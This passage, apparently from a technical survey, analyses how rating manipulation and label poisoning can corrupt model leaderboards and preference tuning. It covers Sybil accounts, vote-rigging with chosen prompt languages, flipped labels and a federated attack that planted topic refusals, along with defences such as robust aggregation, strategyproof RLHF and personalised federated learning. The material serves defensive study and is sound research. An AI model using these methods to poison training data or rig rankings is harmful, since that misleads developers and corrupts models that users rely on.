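A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely each account's votes would be if it belonged to an ordinary user, and flagged accounts below a 1% threshold. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. When Min and colleagues mixed about 20% normal votes into one of their attacks, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

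One way to catch attackers is to add a little noise to the published ranking. An attacker who imitates this ranking then copies errors that ordinary voters would not make. More noise makes attackers easier to catch but makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

If an attacker spreads her votes over many accounts, each account offers little evidence of manipulation. Min and colleagues therefore tested a filter that ignores accounts and discards surprising votes. When past results gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning, the filter threw out any vote for its opponent. This cut the gain from the strongest attacks from about ten places in the ranking to six or seven. Attackers could still benefit from votes that agreed with the expected result.

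The filter also discards many honest votes. Suppose 75% of honest voters prefer model A to model B. The filter removes every vote from the other 25%, and the remaining votes for this pair are unanimous.

### The identification problem

A developer who trains on ratings has the same difficulty. In Gârbacea's example, filtering out raters who disagree with the majority would remove the 40% who prefer caveats, the people personalisation should help most. The model would then learn that everyone prefers directness.

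The difficulty is to tell an organised group from an honest minority when both disagree with the majority and agree among themselves. For any signal $s$, such as a burst of ratings, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{organised}\mid s)}{P(\text{honest}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{organised})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{organised})}{P(s\mid\text{honest})}$$

The signal is useful only if the last fraction is far from 1, meaning that one kind of group produces it much more often than the other. Disagreement with the majority is almost useless as a signal because coordinated groups and honest minorities both show it.

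Fleisig and colleagues show how someone could manipulate a ranking with honest votes. Someone who wants to promote a model can choose a language in which it does well, then vote for whichever answer is better. By adding comparisons in Hungarian, the team raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Adding only 500 comparisons was enough to move some models. Hungarian speakers who found the site on their own could cast the same votes without meaning to promote any model.

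A site could notice a sudden cluster of Hungarian prompts, but attackers could choose a less visible category. When the researchers used categories such as mathematics and creativity instead, models still rose by up to 14 places.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking, but would make small groups easy to capture. If a site with 100,000 votes in 40 languages gave each language 2.5% of the total weight, each vote in a language with only 20 votes would count for 0.125% of the result, 125 times as much as an average vote.

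### Timing, account history and wording

Timing can expose careless attackers, though a patient one can spread the ratings over several weeks. If hundreds of new accounts approve the same obscure answer within a minute, a script is more likely than coincidence. But honest people also act together after a news story, during a class or when someone shares a link, so a burst is a good reason to investigate but not enough to reject the ratings.

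Account history has the best experimental support, since Meta's combined filter used it successfully. It works less well when each account has rated very little. Suppose honest users side with the minority 30% of the time and each has given three ratings. If the ratings are independent, the chance that all three are minority views is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. A service with one million such users would have 27,000 honest accounts with this record. If an attacker's 100 accounts had the same record, removing every account that matched it would remove 270 honest users for every fake account.

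More ratings would reduce such coincidences, but would also make people with consistently unusual tastes stand out. Looking at the range of subjects each person rates helps distinguish these people from attackers. Someone who likes caveats will probably reward them in answers about many subjects, whereas an attacker may have strong views on only one product. But a patient who corrects answers about her rare disease may also have rated only one subject.

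A developer can check facts about an account that do not depend on its owner's opinions, such as the account's age or whether the owner has verified a phone number. These checks are fairer to people with unusual tastes and make it harder for one person to pose as hundreds, but they do not stop hundreds of real people from following a common plan. Huang and colleagues also warn that users may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. A developer that removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, would have to check account histories first.

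Shared wording is strong evidence of coordination when independent people would be unlikely to produce it. If many accounts asked about the wag, the animal that the MIT team invented, a developer could reasonably suspect a common source. Ordinary similarities are much weaker evidence, because people who share a language, dialect or profession also share vocabulary. Different wording is not evidence of honesty, since an attacker can use a language model to rephrase each prompt.

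Even proof that raters had coordinated would not show that they were abusing the system. A patients' association might ask its members to give a thumbs-down to outdated advice about their disease. Their ratings would be correct, even though they would arrive together, come partly from new accounts, use similar terms and contradict earlier ratings.

For a factual dispute like this, the developer can check the advice against medical sources without deciding whether the raters are sincere, but there is no equivalent check for a preference for caveats. Aggregation rules such as the median can limit how far any group moves a shared model, but they also limit honest minorities. If each person's preference affects only their own per-user state, a dishonest rating changes nobody else's answers, and the developer has much less need to know who is honest.

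## Combining ratings so that no rater counts for too much

*Robust aggregation* means combining many contributions by a rule that limits the damage a minority of bad ones can do. Unlike the filters that Meta's researchers tried on trolls, it lets a developer limit each rater's influence without identifying the attackers.

### Caps, medians and trimmed means

The simplest defence is to cap each account's influence. Suppose 999 accounts give one rating each and another account gives 200. Without a cap, that account supplies 200 of the 1,199 ratings, about 17%. If the developer averages each account's ratings first and then averages the accounts, its share falls to 0.1%. This method would also reduce the influence of a careful expert who rated 200 answers by as much as it would a saboteur's.

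A cap does little on an obscure subject, where one account may give the only rating. The developer could wait until 20 accounts have rated a subject before learning from their ratings, but then a patient's correct report about her rare disease would have no effect until 19 other accounts had rated the subject.

Other rules limit how far extreme values can pull the result. Suppose 100 accounts estimate the quality of an answer. The 90 honest ones put it at +1, and ten attackers put it at −20. The mean is

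$$\frac{90\times1+10\times(-20)}{100}=-1.1$$

so a tenth of the accounts have made a good answer look bad. The median, which is the middle value when all the estimates are in order, is still +1. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. With ten dropped from each end, it is also +1. Cutting every estimate back to the range from −1 to +1 and then taking the mean gives 0.8.

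*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explains why trimming works even when an attacker picks a less conspicuous value. If the developer drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, any attacker's value that survives must lie between two honest values that the developer dropped, so it cannot be more extreme than something an honest person submitted. However, trimming always removes honest values too. In the example, all ten values dropped from the top were honest.

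Users can't choose how strongly a thumbs-down counts, so they can't submit an extreme value. Extreme values are a bigger danger in federated learning, where each user's device trains a copy of the model and sends back the changes to its parameters. To limit their effect, the developer can take the median or trimmed mean of the users' changes to each parameter separately.

### A measure of robustness

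Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, measure this protection with a property called $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Suppose $n$ accounts contribute $v_1,\dots,v_n$, each of which is a number or a list of numbers. At most $f$ accounts are bad, and $f$ is less than half of $n$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible set of contributions and every group $U$ of $n-f$ accounts,

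$$\lVert F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_U\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in U}\lVert v_i-\bar v_U\rVert^2$$

where $\bar v_U$ is the group's average. In words, the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among honest contributions. A smaller $\kappa$ means better protection. The condition covers every group of the right size because the developer does not know which one is honest.

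In the example, $n$ is 100 and $f$ is 10. The 90 honest accounts agree exactly, so the right-hand side is zero and a robust rule must return their shared value, +1. The mean is off by 2.1, so no value of $\kappa$ makes it robust.

But $\kappa$ cannot be zero either. As far as the numbers show, the ten accounts at −20 could be honest and ten of those at +1 could be the attackers. The honest average would then be −1.33, with a variance of about 43.6. A rule that returns +1 misses this average by 2.33, and the square of that is 5.44, so $\kappa$ must be at least $5.44/43.6$, or 0.125. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives

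$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

Allouah and colleagues note that $\kappa$ can be as small as the order of $f/n$, so good rules come fairly close to this limit. With $\kappa=0.125$, the result is guaranteed to lie within about 0.35 standard deviations of the honest average. That distance is tiny if honest raters nearly agree, but attackers have much more room if honest raters disagree widely.

### When honest raters disagree

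Suppose 100 honest people vote on whether an answer should include caveats, with 55 in favour and 45 against. Eleven coordinated accounts then vote against, making the result 55 to 56. A cap of one vote per account doesn't change this result. If votes count as +1 and −1, the mean moves from 0.1 to about −0.01, and a trimmed mean that drops 11 votes from each end is also just below zero. The median falls from +1 to −1.

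A tighter guarantee cannot protect the majority here. With 11 bad accounts among 111, $\kappa$ is at least $11/89$, or about 0.124. The honest votes have a variance of 0.99, so even the strongest possible guarantee allows an error of 0.35, and an error of just over 0.1 is enough to reverse the result.

Robust rules therefore protect best where honest raters agree, such as on whether a quoted statistic is correct, and are much weaker on questions of taste. A median can also give an honest minority less weight than a mean does. With Gârbacea's 60–40 split between directness and caveats, the mean is 0.2 in favour of directness, but the median is +1, the same as if everyone had wanted directness.

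*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes two roles that raters may have. They may provide evidence about some fact, or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. Discounting an outlier makes sense if ratings are evidence, because the outlier is probably a mistake. But if raters have authority, an unusual preference is a legitimate vote, and dropping it takes away that person's say.

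The same difficulty arises with model updates. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) write in *Vision Paper* that the coordinate-wise median and a rule called Krum, which selects an update close to many others, assume that honest people's updates are similar. When honest preferences differ, they write, telling a malicious update from an unusual but genuine one is an unsolved problem. This weakens their case for federated training, which relies partly on robust aggregation to contain attackers.

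### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters overstate their preferences, without malice, to make the shared model suit them better.

Suppose five people would like answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and the developer uses the mean, 300. The person who wants 500 words can raise the mean to 500 by claiming to want 1,500. If the developer counts any request above 600 words as 600, her claim still raises the mean to 320.

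With the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating. The length she wants is already above the median of 300 words, so asking for 1,500 doesn't change it. She could change it only by claiming to want fewer than 300 words, which would make the answers even shorter.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater gains by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to preference tuning. They give each of $k$ raters a reward function that says how much she values each response. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average value that rater $i$ gets from a model $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi(\cdot)$ be the model that the developer trains on a set of ratings. The training method is strategyproof if, for every rater,

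$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal D_i^*,\mathcal D_{-i}))\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal D}_i,\mathcal D_{-i}))\big]$$

where $\mathcal D_i^*$ holds her truthful ratings, $\tilde{\mathcal D}_i$ holds ratings based on any false preferences, and $\mathcal D_{-i}$ holds everyone else's ratings. The inequality must hold whatever the others report. A method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if lying can gain her at most $\varepsilon$.

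One strategic rater can greatly worsen the result of a method that lacks this property. In a simplified version of their example, eleven people choose between two answers. Ten of them value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Answer B ends with a joke, and nobody cares about jokes. The developer estimates how much each person values each answer, caps each estimate at 12, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the eleventh person rates as though she adored jokes, her estimate for B reaches 12, and B wins by 12 to 10. The true total value falls from 10 to 0.01.

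She stays within the cap on the size of preferences that applies to everyone, so it does not stop her. A cap of 1 would stop her, but it would also shrink the sincere preference of someone to whom the answer matters 12 times as much.

The formal result concerns an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of welfare, meaning the raters' average value. For any $\varepsilon>0$, with one strategic rater and plenty of data, worst-case welfare is at most $\varepsilon$, while the best model would achieve at least $BL-2\varepsilon$. $B$ limits the size of a rater's preferences, and $L$ limits the size of a response's features. The proof adds up the raters' values where the definition averages them, so the best average in the example, with $k$ raters, is nearer $BL/k$, but the strategic rater still destroys almost all of it.

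### The cost of making lies pointless

Developers cannot simply demand strategyproof training, because it can greatly reduce the model's welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method has a worst-case expected loss of at least $(k-1)/k$, on a scale where the best model's welfare is about 1. The trained model's welfare can therefore be as low as $1/k$ of the best possible. With 100 raters, that is 1%, and collecting more ratings does not raise it.

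The proof turns the choice of a model into an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, implies that a strategyproof election must either obey one fixed voter or restrict itself to two fixed candidates. (If the rule may use chance, it must be a lottery over such rules.)

Both kinds of rule can give very poor results. Suppose rater 1 values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less, while the other 99 value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A rule that always picks rater 1's favourite chooses A, for a total of about 1, when B would have given nearly 100. A rule that chooses between only two fixed answers fails when everyone dislikes both.

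This worst case arises when people may rank three or more answers in any order. It did not apply to the median in the word-count example, because everyone preferred lengths closer to their own favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar restriction on preferences that would make a median work for preference tuning.

They assume that a response has $d$ known features, such as length or formality, and that each person's reward is linear (a weighted sum of those features). They also assume that the model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction that raters favour. This makes each feature a choice between two directions, and nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options.

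The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm first uses maximum likelihood to estimate each rater's weights from her comparisons. It then forms a set of plausible weights around each estimate. For every combination of weights from these sets, it computes the median across raters for each feature separately. It picks the model with the best worst-case performance across the resulting medians.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more than

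$$C\,c_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $n$ is now the number of comparisons from each rater, and $c_i$ is small if her comparisons cover every kind of model that might result. When everyone is truthful, the loss of welfare is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,c^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c^*$ is the corresponding measure for the best model alone. The first part shrinks as more people take part. The second grows with the number of people unless each of them supplies many more comparisons. Ignoring the constants, logarithms and coverage, it drops below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $k^2d$. For 1,000 raters and ten features, that is ten million comparisons from each rater. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer, but the researchers ran no experiments to find out.

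The theorem's assumptions do not fit large language models well. People's tastes are rarely a weighted sum of a few known features, and making an answer shorter usually makes it less detailed. The theorem also assumes that each rater is given a fixed set of comparisons, but a chatbot's users write their own prompts, and the attack by the MIT researchers depended on their being able to do so.

### When accounts are cheap

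All of these guarantees assume that each account belongs to a different person. The strategyproofness result also requires the developer to know who gave each rating, and it covers only one rater lying at a time.

In the earlier example, five people want answers of different lengths. If the person who wants 500 words opens four more accounts and gives the same honest answer from each, the sorted requests are 100, 200, 300, 400 and five of 500. The median rises from 300 to 500, which is the length she wanted. She could not have moved it closer to 500 by lying from a single account.

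An influence cap weakens in the same way, because an attacker with $m$ accounts has $m$ times the capped influence. Trimming fails once there are more attacking accounts than the developer planned for. In the first example, if the attacker runs 30 accounts instead of ten and the developer still drops ten values from each end, the trimmed mean is −3.2. The median stays at +1 until she has as many accounts as the 90 honest ones.

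*FedGuard* (2025) warns that attackers can easily control many devices in federated learning, and that similarity-based defences get much weaker when many participants are malicious or when honest participants' data differ widely. A cap or a median therefore gives little protection without some check that makes new accounts hard or expensive to create.

### Robust preference tuning

Ordinary training already resists some attacks. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified linear setting, an attacker cannot achieve certain targets unless the amount of tampering grows in proportion to the length of training. To defend against other attacks, researchers have mostly changed how the model learns from each comparison.

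Two methods treat bad labels as outliers. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) trims the data, fitting the reward model to all comparisons except the share that fit worst. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, estimate a separate correction for each suspicious label. Their guarantee requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover a service where a constant 5% of ratings are bad.

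Robust DPO, or rDPO, instead corrects the loss for a known rate of errors. If each label has a chance $\epsilon$ of being the wrong way round, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

On average, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of the wrong labels. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The formula uses one error rate for all the data, so it would do almost nothing against an attacker who concentrates on one subject.

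In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 19,852 comparisons after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. Another model then judged its answers against those of a copy trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two did equally well.

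| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, which treats every label as slightly uncertain | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reverse | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, which gives each comparison its own weight | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

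RW-DPO, the team's own method, gives each comparison a weight $w$ from 0 to 1. At 1 the model learns from the label as usual, at one half it learns nothing from it, and at 0 it learns the opposite. The weight stays at 1 unless the predictions of the model being trained clearly contradict the label.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO performed best and did not get worse as more labels were flipped, even though cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. Neither of the top two methods succeeded by finding most of the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so part of their gain may come from repairing mistakes already in the data or from some other effect on training.

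Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any detector can learn from one label. Suppose a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, and $d^*$ is the true difference in reward between the two responses. Even a detector that knows $d^*$ will be wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d^*|}}$$

When honest people split 55 to 45, $d^*$ is about 0.2 and the detector is wrong 45% of the time. It is much more accurate when nearly everyone agrees, for the same reason that medians are.

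Random flips are also an easier test than an attack. In separate simulations with a simple linear model, RW-DPO cut DPO's error from 0.632 to 0.381 when the flips were random, but only from 0.666 to 0.526 when they depended on a feature unrelated to people's true preferences. Someone who targets a single product or subject produces flips of this harder kind, which the language-model experiment did not include.

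A developer may not notice the damage in the usual statistics. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16.3% of labels halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap for a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, took swapping 32.6%. The small model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly when 30% of the labels were wrong.

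Another approach estimates how reliable each rater is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start each rater at a reliability of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance that her label is correct. If the model gives a probability $p$ that her preferred response really is better, and her reliability is $\eta$, the method's confidence in that label is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training gives weight $w$ to her label and $1-w$ to its opposite. The method then updates its estimate of her reliability towards the average confidence in her labels and repeats the process. Models trained this way on a dataset with 227 human annotators were tested on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The method raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

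Modelling each rater can also limit the influence of a crude saboteur. In a small synthetic test with two ordinary human raters and two AI judges, *BayesJudge* (2026) added a rater who always chose option A. The model learned that this rater's answers did not depend on the question, and its uncertainty about the correct answers barely changed. A saboteur who answered most questions honestly and lied about one would be harder to detect.

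Reliability scores depend on raters keeping the same identity. An attacker whose score has collapsed can open a new account and, in the set-up of Cao and colleagues, start again at 0.9. An honest person with unusual tastes who keeps her account does not get this reset. If her estimated reliability falls to 0.2, then on a question where the model is undecided, training gives 80% of the weight to the opposite of what she chose.

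## How much a personal model should learn from other people

A median or a cap still gives everyone the same model. A personal model limits strangers' influence by relying mainly on its own user's ratings, but one person gives few ratings, so chance has a large effect on what the model learns.

### Balancing one user's ratings against everyone else's

Allouah and colleagues worked out how far a personal model should trust other people when some of them are attackers. In their simplest case, $n$ users each give $m$ ratings, and at most $f$ of the users are malicious. An honest user's ratings vary around her true average with variance $\sigma^2$. Her assistant estimates that average as

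$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat y_i+\lambda\,F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the average of her own ratings and $F$ is a robust rule, such as a trimmed mean, applied to all the users' averages. The collaboration level $\lambda$ plays the same part as $\alpha$ in the simpler formula.

The estimate can go wrong because ratings contain chance error, because other honest people have different tastes, and because attackers pull $F$ away from the honest average. Allouah and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most three times

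$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}-2\lambda A+\lambda^2\big[(\kappa+1)A+H+\kappa\Delta^2\big],\qquad A=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

- $\sigma^2/m$ is the squared error to expect if the assistant uses only her own $m$ ratings.
- $A$ is slightly smaller than that, because the honest average includes her own ratings.
- $H$ is the squared distance between her true average and the average of all honest users.
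- $\Delta^2$ is the variance of honest users' true averages, so it measures how much their tastes differ.
- $\kappa$ measures how far attackers can pull the robust rule.

The term $-2\lambda A$ is the benefit of borrowing other people's evidence, and the terms in $\lambda^2$ are the cost. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best balance:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{A}{(\kappa+1)A+H+\kappa\Delta^2}$$

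The factor of three comes from the method of proof and doesn't affect $\lambda^*$. If there are no attackers and $F$ is the plain mean, $\kappa$ is zero and the expression without that factor equals the error exactly, so $\lambda^*=A/(A+H)$ is the best choice. With attackers, $\lambda^*$ gives the best guarantee but may not be the best choice against a particular attack.

### A worked example

Suppose 600 people score short answers out of 100. Each person's scores have a standard deviation of 15, and people's true averages have a standard deviation of 2. For a typical user, $H$ and $\Delta^2$ are both about 4. For illustration, let $\kappa$ be $f/n$, which is about 0.17 with 100 attackers. The last three columns show the expression above, without the factor of three, for 100 attackers.

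| Ratings per user | $\lambda^*$, no attackers | $\lambda^*$, 100 attackers | Error, own ratings only | Error, full collaboration | Error at $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 45.0 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

The 100 attackers lower $\lambda^*$ by a seventh in every row, while going from 20 ratings to 200 lowers it by 70%. In this example, the amount of feedback a user has given matters much more than the presence of attackers. At 200 ratings, full collaboration gives more than four times the error of ignoring everyone else. If attackers shift the robust average by three points, the estimate moves by 1.9 points for a user with 20 ratings and by 0.6 for a user with 200.

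These figures are slightly optimistic. With 100 attackers among 600 users, $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f) = 0.25$. Allouah and colleagues use this value in their predictions, and it lowers $\lambda^*$ to 0.59 at 20 ratings and 0.18 at 200.

The right level also depends on how unusual the user is. With 20 ratings, 100 attackers and $\kappa=f/n$, the level should be 0.82 for a user whose taste matches the honest average exactly and 0.38 for a user four points away from it. But the assistant cannot look up $H$, because it depends on the honest average, which the assistant is trying to estimate. If a developer used a typical value for everybody, both users' levels would be 0.63, and the unusual user's model would learn too much from strangers.

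### What the experiments found

Allouah and colleagues tested the formula on simulated users with the same numbers as in the example. Each attacker reversed the sign of its honest report, and the robust rule averaged each contribution with similar ones before trimming the extremes. Over 20 runs, the best level closely matched the formula's predictions. It was near 1 when honest users had similar tastes. With 100 attackers it never reached 1, however noisy the ratings were.

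With 150 attackers, choosing the right level halved the error compared with using only a person's own ratings. The formula predicts almost the same reduction, 49%, if $\kappa$ has its smallest possible value of 0.5. So even when a quarter of the accounts are hostile, ignoring other people's ratings can be a poor defence for a user who has given only 20 noisy ratings.

The team also trained small classifiers for 20 users to recognise handwritten digits and to detect phishing websites from their features. With three or six attackers and little data per user, an intermediate level of collaboration gave the best accuracy on digits. With nine attackers, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy despite the robust rule, and users could do better by learning alone.

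For classifiers, the theory gives a rougher formula, which ignores constants:

$$\lambda^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2}$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. $P$ measures how complex the model is, $\Phi$ how much the user's data differ from other people's, and $G^2$ how much honest users disagree about the direction in which training should move the model. If $\Phi$ is larger than $\sqrt{P/m}$, the user should learn alone even if everyone else is honest. A complex model raises this threshold, because one person's data are too few to train it. This is one reason to keep the personal part of a language model small.

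### What does not carry over to language models

The formula for averages applies to a single number, but a chatbot's user has opinions on thousands of subjects. She may agree with everyone about whether a program runs and with hardly anyone about jokes, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits her. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) proposes setting the balance separately for each example and giving other participants more weight on the kinds of data they handle well. It also reports that most personalised methods in federated learning fail to beat training on local data alone.

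Another option is to learn only from similar people. If the true averages in a group differ by 0.5 points instead of 2, then with 20 ratings each and no attackers, $\lambda^*$ is 0.98, and the assistant relies almost completely on the group. An attacker could exploit this by imitating the group's tastes until the system admits her and then giving false ratings. If 100 attackers joined a group with 60 honest members, the attackers would be the majority, and no robust rule could offer a guarantee.

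The result for classifiers also assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. Its algorithm has every user request a gradient from every other user at every step. With a million users, that would be about a trillion gradients each time, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inefficient. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) studies a set-up closer to practice, in which users share most of a model and each keeps a personal final part.

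Attackers of language models can also be more selective than the simulated attackers. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a single malicious participant in federated training made a language model refuse requests about certain topics, despite robust aggregation. The model's other abilities were little affected. Such an attack would barely change the average error over all subjects.

Finally, the formula treats the user's true average as the right answer, so it cannot protect a user from her own ratings if she rates encouragement to gamble highly.

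### Ditto's personal copies

An older method ties a personal model to a shared one without fixing the mixture directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, proposed it for federated learning. All the devices train a shared model $w$ in the usual way. Each device also trains a private model $v$, which never leaves it, by minimising

$$L(v)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-w\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the error on the device's own data and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull towards the shared model. At $\gamma=0$ the device learns alone, and as $\gamma$ grows its model approaches the shared one.

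In the simple case of estimating an average, $L(v)=\tfrac12(v-\hat y)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the average of the device's own data. The best private model is then

$$v=\frac{\hat y+\gamma w}{1+\gamma}$$

which corresponds to a collaboration level of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. If there are no attackers, the best $\gamma$ is the squared chance error divided by the variance between users. In the example with 20 ratings each, that is $11.25/4$, or 2.8, and the collaboration level is again 0.74.

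The two theories differ sharply about attackers, however. Li and colleagues assume that attackers' values are centred on the same point as honest users' values but are more spread out. If 100 of the 600 users are attackers whose values are ten times as spread out, Ditto's formula lowers the level only from 0.74 to 0.73, because the attackers mostly cancel one another out. Attackers who coordinate would all push in the same direction, so the lower levels that Allouah and colleagues recommend are safer.

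*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) proves that a method of the same family is robust. In this method, devices send one-bit signals, so an attacker cannot send an extreme value.

### Why fairness and robustness compete

Li and colleagues also found that efforts to treat users equally can help attackers. They call a model fair if it is about as accurate for one user as for another. A common way to achieve this is to give extra weight in training to devices on which the model does badly. Attackers who submit wrong labels can get this extra weight too, because the model also does badly on their devices.

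The team tested this on images of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The images on poisoned devices had random labels. The table gives average accuracy on the honest devices.

| Devices with poisoned labels | Shared model | Shared model trained for fairness | Own data only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.9% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 63.6% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 56.2% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
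| 80% | 57.4% | 47.8% | 60.7% | 67.2% |

When a fifth of the devices were poisoned, the ordinary shared model lost about three percentage points of accuracy and the fair one lost 17. Robust rules, the opposite remedy, discard some honest people's unusual updates, and in these tests several of these rules made accuracy more uneven across users. Ditto avoids much of the conflict between fairness and robustness because the shared model doesn't have to fit everybody. A device with unusual data can correct the shared model locally, without needing more influence over it.

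The private copy gives only limited protection. In another attack, malicious devices enlarged their updates to dominate the average. When 20% of devices did this, the shared model's accuracy fell to 31.4%, and Ditto reached 61.3%, slightly less than the 62.0% from training on a device's own data alone. In a milder version of the attack, with 10% of devices malicious, also limiting the size of each update raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. Personal models therefore work better alongside a robust shared model than as a substitute for one.

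In these tests, Ditto also benefited from information that a chatbot's user lacks. Each device chose its own $\gamma$ using data set aside for the purpose, but Li and colleagues assumed that the device could tell whether an attack was strong, and if so they offered it smaller values. They left the study of backdoors for future work. A backdoor might go unnoticed in a private model, because the user's own data would rarely contain the trigger and so would do little to remove it.

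### Extra weight for users who are hard to fit

The same conflict could arise in newer work on language models. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train reward models that adapt to a person from a few comparisons. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of two scoring functions, and only the weights differ between people. Training starts every user's weights at the same values, adjusts them on 10% of that user's comparisons and tests them on the rest. It then uses the test errors to update the starting values and the scoring functions.

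To avoid neglecting people with unusual tastes, the method multiplies the loss $L_i$ of user $i$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen so that about half the users in each training batch lie above it. Cai and colleagues describe the users it favours as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". An honest person with rare tastes fits that description, and so does someone pressing buttons at random.

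An attacker might well pass for such a person. The main experiments used batches of only two users, so she would only need to be harder to fit than one other person. Suppose her loss is 1.6, the other user's is 0.4 and the threshold is halfway between them. Her multiplier is then 0.77 and the other user's is 0.23, so the system weights her loss about 3.3 times as heavily as the other user's, before allowing for its larger size.

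A malicious user who gains weight does not necessarily steer the model. If she lies consistently, her personal weights may adapt to the lies, and her loss falls. If she answers at random, her loss stays high but her ratings push in no particular direction. Even so, poisoned devices with random labels did serious damage in the Ditto experiment once the fair method favoured them. Several accounts might also combine high loss with a common direction if they agreed on a pattern that the two shared functions could not express. Cai and colleagues did not test malicious users, so the size of the risk is unknown.

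The extra weight improved accuracy only slightly on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. For users seen in training, average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 64.8%, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of them rose from 37.5% to 37.9%. A developer who expects attackers might reasonably give up that gain.

### Personal parts on a frozen model

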